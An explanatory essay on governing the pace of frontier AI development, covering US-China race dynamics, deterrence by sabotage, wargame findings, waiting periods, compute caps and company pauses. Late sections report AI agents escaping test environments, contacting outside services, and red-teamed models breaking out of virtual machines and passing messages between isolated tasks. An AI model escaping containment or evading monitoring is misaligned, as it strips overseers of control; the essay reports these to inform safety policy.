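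China might even gain more than the United States from a merger. ChinaTalk reported estimates that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, but they were scattered across small clusters and many stood idle. If pooling them allowed a training run ten times as large as before, that would bring Chinese progress forward by about 20 months at the usual rate of growth, enough to erase the American lead. This is only an illustration, because the chips may be too varied or too far apart to work together, and Chinese companies may since have built larger clusters.

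Forethought also points out that China might try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan's chip exports. A blockade would hurt American developers most if they had few chips in reserve, but China also depends on foreign chips.

Politics could prevent the United States from using a larger lead for safety. If Congress funded a merged project to beat China, a president who paused it would seem to be defeating its purpose. The Manhattan Project was meant to beat Germany, but it did not slow down when Germany surrendered. Forethought's best guess is that racing with China would probably intensify.

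Supporters of a patient public developer face a trade-off between reassuring China and building a lead. Forethought's argument that a public project would have a calming effect depends on the project speeding up first and slowing down later, so China would see an American acceleration long before any restraint. A project that went slowly from the start would look less threatening, but it would use up its lead instead of adding to it.

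### Theft and sabotage

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to build AGI also make the race extremely dangerous. Supporters of a US race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are right, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might take great risks to stop it.

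China could steal the project's research and keep up, in which case the United States would have paid for its rival's progress. Even the Manhattan Project leaked important secrets to the Soviet Union. If American security were good enough to prevent theft, China would have more reason to attack before the project finished. It might choose a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons.

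Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no Chinese rival to race. The United States might keep its progress secret, but its electricity use, construction and hiring would be hard to hide. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, which would require a close race and leave the United States no spare time for safety.

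Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that satellites could watch a project in the American desert, missiles could reach it, and many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese citizens. They predict a standoff in which each country holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects its rivals to disable the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

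An attacker could start with spying and move on to secret sabotage. A bribed employee might tamper with the training data, or hackers might make chips fail more often. Large training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim might not notice. If secret sabotage failed, the attacker could openly damage the cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the buildings. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

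Deterrence of this kind would slow frontier AI development without a treaty, which might appeal to people who want more time for safety work. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it could not stop AI progress permanently. They also worry that if developers learned to protect themselves against hacking and other sabotage, countries would have only missiles left to threaten one another with.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would go that far. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and cyberattacks may not be enough to end a rival's programme. Bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country would be an enormous risk to take over research that looked harmless. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly.

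Foreign governments are much more likely to steal from a public project than to attack it, since theft costs less and gives them something useful. Katzke and Futerman's warning about war assumes that leaders also believe superintelligence would be decisive. Leaders who doubted this would have less reason to attack or to race.

Public ownership might not make a frontier AI project much more alarming to foreign governments. In mid-2026 there were reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and The Cairo Review says that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency. Chinese analysts already take such ties as proof that American labs serve the state. A private lab whose AI was rapidly improving itself would alarm Beijing for the same reasons as a public one. The project's stated purpose may matter more than who owns it. A public lab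 that published its safety research and built models for hospitals would be less alarming than a secret programme to achieve military dominance.

### Slowing down by agreement

Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement is possible because both countries would prefer mutual restraint to winning a race. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

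Suppose one country believes there is a probability *p* that the other will hold back. Its expected scores are:

Holding back: 10*p*

Racing: 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better if *p* is greater than one ninth, or about 11 percent. An agreement could therefore work even if inspectors miss some cheating.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game gave the opposite result because a country that raced alone scored more than it would under mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back for restraint to give the higher score. If it were worth 10 or more, restraint would never give a higher score. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they expect the lone racer to face war, loss of control over its AI, or a seizure of power at home. Leaders who were confident that they could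 avoid all three would value racing alone much more highly.

Distrust can lead a government to build superintelligence even when its leaders know the danger. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks its own superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of escaping control, but also that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if the United States holds back. It therefore goes ahead.

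Inspections can reduce distrust, but they may also reveal military secrets, which is a common reason arms-control talks fail. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an easier case because developing it needs enormous data centres that satellites can see, and they expect these to be distinguishable from the ones used for ordinary civilian AI. That distinction looks doubtful while private companies lead the field, because they use much the same chips and staff for their most advanced systems as for their commercial products. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers could split training between many smaller sites.

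A single public project might make inspection easier, because it could keep frontier training in a few separate buildings. A government can also promise more on behalf of a lab it controls. But the project would probably also do military work, and Washington would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into its most sensitive programme.

The public exchanges of September 2026 did little to build trust. After Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all spoke in favour of slowing down, Beijing called the appeals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei had also written in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, so his message to Beijing was partly hostile. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. In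 the quoted remarks, Beijing attacked the way Americans made the proposal but did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did. Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up.

Some narrower cooperation may be possible. According to an essay in The Cairo Review, written before U.S.-China talks planned for 2026, the best realistic outcome was that the race would continue but the two governments would reach an understanding about a few extreme dangers, such as biological weapons and terrorists' access to AI, and about how to communicate after an incident. The essay warns that if the United States combines safety proposals with efforts to keep China behind, Beijing will treat the proposals as another form of containment.

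### What happened in 43 simulated races

Nobody has yet seen how China responds to a public frontier project, but people have acted out similar situations. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, which they describe in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Players divide into four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and a large technology company from each country. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policies and assigns its researchers without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can also keep their actions secret. A facilitator works out the results, sometimes by rolling dice.

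Cooperation was hard and usually happened only when a government partnered with its companies or nationalised them. The Chinese team could nationalise a company more easily, while the American team more often settled for a partnership. In many of these partnerships, the American companies kept the final say on whether to release their most powerful AI.

Controlling companies at home did not bring peace between the countries. Teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly in only a few games, and they often broke the agreement in secret. Theft of models or research was among the most common events across the games, and it sometimes erased a lead just before the end. In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing.

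The games also give some reason to doubt that players will be patient when it matters. Facilitators almost always gave teams the choice to wait before releasing their most powerful AI, but no team ever delayed because of an immediate safety concern, even though many players worked on AI risk or were training to do so. Games went better when players had paused earlier, before anyone was close to finishing.

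Role-play can show how one plausible decision leads to another and expose problems that a plan has missed, but it can't show how likely these events are. The rules gave teams ways to win, which made it tempting to treat the game as a contest. They also let companies create new problems faster than governments could respond, so the finding that governments were too slow partly reflects the design. Players could also order an attack without harming anyone, while a real president has to consider the people who would die in the resulting war.

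The evidence also comes from a narrow group of people. The three people who ran the games had helped design them, and they drew their lessons largely from memory, with written reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, well-educated people from Europe and North America. They tended to play China as more consistent than the United States and at least as serious about safety, but this mainly shows what Western players expect of Beijing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and would like other teams to run similar games in other regions.

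## Slowing the frontier while private firms keep building it

A government can limit how fast private companies develop frontier AI without owning them. It can impose the same limit on every company, or take over only the work it considers most dangerous. Companies can also slow down voluntarily, alone or together.

| Arrangement | Who sets the pace | Rivalry at home | Lead over foreign developers |
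|---|---|---|---|
| One company pauses alone | The company | Continues, and rivals may gain | Hardly changes, unless the company was well ahead |
| Companies agree on common limits | The companies jointly | Continues below the limit | Shrinks if foreign developers stay out |
| Law delays the use of new models in AI research | Legislators and a regulator | Continues, with the same wait for everyone | Shrinks by up to about five months |
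| Law caps the compute each company spends on research | Legislators and a regulator | Continues, but shifts toward products | Could run out, since the estimated delay is a year |
| Allied governments and companies share one project | The project's governing body | Ends if every developer joins | Grows at first if members pool their chips |
| One project trains the base models and companies build on them | The project, for base models only | Continues in products | Grows at first if the project gets the companies' chips |

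A rule that covers every domestic developer removes a good excuse for hurrying, because no company falls behind its domestic rivals by obeying. It also leaves several labs able to find faults in one another's models, and avoids the hiring and budget problems of a nationalised lab. But it applies only to developers the government can regulate, and the companies it restrains have the money and expertise to influence how legislators write it.

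### Amodei's proposals

The plan that Amodei published in September 2026 has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else and has begun working with evaluators.

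Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output or delay products. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to train stronger models before the summer, a court might treat them as a cartel, whatever their motives. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support. A law that set the same limit for each company would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to make a deal with each other.

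Amodei (2026) outlined such a law on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A speed limit would stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement.

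The law would set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports both points but considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate".

Critics also distrust the plan because it comes from Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic wants the government to require the tests and audits the company already carries out, which would give it an advantage over competitors. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf argues that an evaluator working inside Anthropic for a fifth of an engineer's salary would eventually apply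 for a job there. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

Karpf wrote this before the second essay, which proposes a law that would give evaluators some of the government backing Karpf thinks they need. The salary gap would remain, and government inspectors would face it too. A regulator could at least charge all developers a fee and pay the evaluators itself, so that no company would choose or pay its own evaluators.

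### A wait before new models do research

Under the speed limit in Amodei's second essay, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

A waiting period slows research by less than its full length, because researchers continue to work with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 25 percent faster. During a 60-day wait, the company does work with the old model that would have taken 48 days with the new one, so it loses 12 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 30 days. The wait therefore has little effect while people do most of the research and a larger effect as AI takes over, and the losses add up over successive models.

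Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project added a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, to its model of AI progress. In the model, the wait delayed AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges.

The calculation generously assumes that every small improvement to a model starts a new wait. Amodei would apply the rule only to significantly more capable models, so a company might avoid the wait by making many small upgrades, unless the regulator counted them together.

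In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, a separate analysis using the same model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. They note that this is much less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days as an experiment. Gould and Bostock estimate that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days if the company kept it up. The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Amodei's first essay had reminded him of a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when the only safe choice is to stop. After reading the second, he thinks it would have been fairer to say that the driver slows only to 85.

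Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The AI Futures Project estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks that figure is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use better methods.

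### A cap on research compute

The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit how much compute a company spends on making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that a company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check.

In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 19 percent for serving customers and 4 percent for research that does not advance capabilities, such as some safety work. A cap would make it move most of the research compute to other uses. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

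Lowering research's share of compute from 64 to 15 percent cuts research compute by more than three-quarters. But if the company's total compute grew fourfold a year, as the largest training runs have, research compute would return to its old level in a little over a year. A fixed cap therefore provides mainly a one-time delay, and a government that wanted to keep slowing research would have to keep lowering the cap. Larsen and Dean see the extra year as time to negotiate something more durable.

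A cap would hurt a company's income less than a ban on releases, because the company could use the freed chips to serve customers. In a milder version of the example, the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Competition would shift from building the next model to selling the current one, and customers might get lower prices. Investors who had paid for future dominance would be worse off.

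The main difficulty is deciding what counts as capabilities research. An experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and a company can use conversations with customers as training data. Larsen and Dean would count any work that advances capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Their definition closes a loophole but could discourage useful safety research.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a waiting period also needs audited compute reports. Otherwise, a company could announce that it was holding back its new model while running it on chips that nobody was checking.

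Two members of the AI Futures Project judge caps on AI R&D compute to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better (elifland and romeo, 2026, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*). They think the best policy would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more effect later.

A California bill introduced in December would both cap research compute and impose a waiting period from April 2027, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The bill covers only developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the compute of GPT-4. Those thresholds exempt small companies, so the bill is less likely than a general licensing rule to protect large companies from newcomers.

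### Cheap tests and expensive delays

Most safety rules cost far less than a cap or a wait. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander examines state laws that require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities. He puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a large company, which would pay higher salaries.

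Before GPT-6 came out, Alexander expected its training to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so the testing would be at most a thousandth of the total. People at AI labs suggested about 1 percent, because most of the cost of testing comes from complexity, staff and delay. Outside audits and technology for tracking chips might add another 1 percent. By this estimate, a country that could train a model 10 times as large as its rival's could still train one about 9.8 times as large after paying for all this.

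The largest training runs usually grow fourfold a year, or 2 percent in about five days. The AI Futures Project estimates the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait in months. Testing mostly costs money, which developers have, and some of it can be done alongside other work. A waiting period deliberately keeps a company from using its best research tool, and hiring more testers does not shorten the wait.

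Alexander's estimate therefore rebuts the claim that ordinary safety testing would hand the lead to China, but it doesn't show that the United States could slow down without losing much of its lead. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States could slow down and still stay ahead, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

The rules might even protect the American lead. One of the laws Alexander discusses requires developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chip tracking would make smuggling harder. Alexander also compares the burden of safety rules with the effect of selling advanced chips to China. Those sales could reduce the American compute advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold.

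### What companies have done alone

OpenAI halted development of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had already slowed training and moved resources to safety in August. The slowdown followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a further reason: early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability the company classes as critical.

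On 20 September, an OpenAI agent assigned to look up information in a closed test environment found a gap in the network's filters and contacted a public chatbot outside. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its newest models and abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

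Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). They gave no figure there. ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on kept running, so OpenAI did not lose its current sales. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, every 100,000 idle chips would have cost about $79 million over the 11 days, and the lost training run may have cost more.

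OpenAI's pause shows that a private developer can stop for 11 days after an embarrassing incident without a government order. It provides little evidence about the cost of keeping a finished model off the market for six months. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's competitors, was also working at less than full speed. After its own models escaped during safety tests, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training.

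OpenAI used the pause to change how it works. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. The company also told its strongest models to attack the new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found ways to escape from secure virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that should have been separate. A short pause can give a company time to repair a network, but it can't settle whether a model would behave well with network access.

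Anthropic's restraint does not seem to have alarmed investors. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait and the pretraining delay. Investors may have thought the measures would cost little, or hoped that a law would soon restrain competitors too. Other news may also have moved the price.

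Amodei believes one company's example can change the others. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits do this, competitors become much more interested in the practice. Amodei admits this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging its competitors to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety.

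### When to slow down

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI now wants developers to adopt shared limits because a company that holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is lower when predictions are better.

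OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. The company's models began solving open problems in mathematics when the loss fell to about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. Developers would promise not to cross a first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

Losses are hard to compare between companies because each company measures loss on its own private code and may split code into fragments differently. Suppose two models predict a line of code equally well, but one company's software splits it into 10 fragments and the other's into 20. The second model's loss per fragment is then half as large. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more fragments per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to a limit than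 they are.

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan raises the more serious problem that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. Anthropic warns that this shift may be more dangerous. A limit based on loss alone would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 as equals, because both have a loss of about 0.904. Yet they score 127 and 142.5, respectively, on Anthropic's internal capability index.

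The alternative is to judge each model by its risks. Amodei would block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved enough. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises plans that rely on safety cases. Like Hastings-Woodhouse, Westover doubts that anyone can yet make a convincing one for a very capable model, so the decision would rest on disputed judgements made under strong pressure to continue. Companies might carry on as before, but with official approval. A public developer that relied on safety cases would have the same difficulty, though it might be more willing to accept a decision not to proceed.

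Westover also thinks such rules may take effect too late. The AI Futures Project therefore wants to slow research now.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, takes a more cautious view of pacing. It examined a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. IFP found evidence that AI is taking over more of this research, but thinks the resulting risks and the value of pacing are much harder to measure. It also calls the term "pacing" vague. Leicht (2026) agrees in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* and warns that policymakers will later turn to a flawed mechanism if nobody works out a good one now.

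IFP proposes that the government identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If companies crossed one, the government would encourage them to move chips and staff to safety research, protection against AI-enabled attacks or the wider use of existing AI. Until then, the government would prepare, for instance by giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and building a data centre whose activity outsiders could verify.

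According to IFP, any early measure should meet five conditions:

- It targets only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It hardly slows the spread of existing AI, or even speeds it up.
- It costs little, or is worth having anyway, if the feared risks never appear.
- It does not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It does not create a regulator that officials are likely to misuse.

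Amodei's waiting period would let existing AI keep spreading, because customers could use a new model while the company's researchers waited. But it could leave careful countries at a disadvantage, since a foreign developer could use an equally capable model at once. A compute cap that began immediately would also restrict research that turned out to be harmless. But IFP's version would not satisfy people who want AI to advance more slowly than it does today, because IFP says that "paced" AI research could still be much faster than now.

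Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note in *How to pace the US frontier* that domestic rules can also slow foreign firms that rely on copying or stealing American work. Amodei would add stricter controls on chips. According to his second essay, the United States has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline does not limit anyone's pace.

### A project shared by allies

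*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting private companies keep building AI at first, under gradually stricter rules. They would have to tell the government about planned frontier training runs, later also assess the risks before training, and perhaps eventually get approval. To look for undeclared runs, auditors could send coded questions to random chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with such a run.

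An international agency would check that each country enforced such rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. Countries outside the system could not import advanced chips, which would give governments a reason to join and bring many foreign developers under the rules. The import ban would put less pressure on China as its own chip industry grew.

The United States and its allies would then form a public-private partnership to carry out frontier training runs. It would start with a pilot and expand if the pilot worked. Existing frontier projects would join later, and agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield argues that such a partnership could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than a project run by one country or by large technology companies. Allies with a real say in decisions could object if the United States wanted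 to dominate others with the technology or cut safety work. They could also slow decisions, which might appeal to people who want a patient developer.

Until the other developers joined, the partnership would add one more competitor to the race, as an ambitious public option would. Companies might also see little reason to join. Belfield expected frontier training to become too expensive for nearly every company by 2030, but private investors have since invested enormous sums. The government would probably need to make access to chips depend on joining, which would feel to companies much like a takeover.

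Belfield also thinks building these institutions may take years or decades. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic estimate that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, according to IFP. If a partnership began with a pilot in 2027, its members could still be negotiating its expansion when the most dangerous stage arrived.

### One project for pretraining

A narrower design would centralise only the stage that needs the most chips in one place. It is a version of Forethought's idea of a single project that trains and tests models while private companies sell them. The closely monitored project would do all large-scale pretraining and any later training its safety tests required. At least half a dozen companies would adapt the models for particular uses and run further safety tests.

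Only the project could increase pretraining compute, so no domestic rival would push it to hurry. A law would forbid it from selling products, which would keep it from charging monopoly prices or using huge profits to influence politics. The arrangement resembles an electricity market in which one body runs the grid and many companies sell the power.

Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 shows a weakness in this design, because much of the difference between them arose after pretraining, at the stage left to competing companies. If the project slowed pretraining, the companies would have an even stronger reason to race on reinforcement learning. The project would therefore have to control large-scale reinforcement learning too, or a regulator would have to limit it. Each added control would leave the companies less to compete over and bring the design closer to a full merger.

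The project would also keep considerable power, since it would have each new model before anyone else and might train AI agents to do research as part of its safety work. Banning it from selling products would not stop it from using those agents to improve its own models, so it would need a waiting period or a compute cap as much as a private lab does. Thieves could also steal a finished model from any company that received a copy. The project could reduce that risk by keeping the models on its own computers and letting companies adapt them there, but the companies would then depend on the project for their business.
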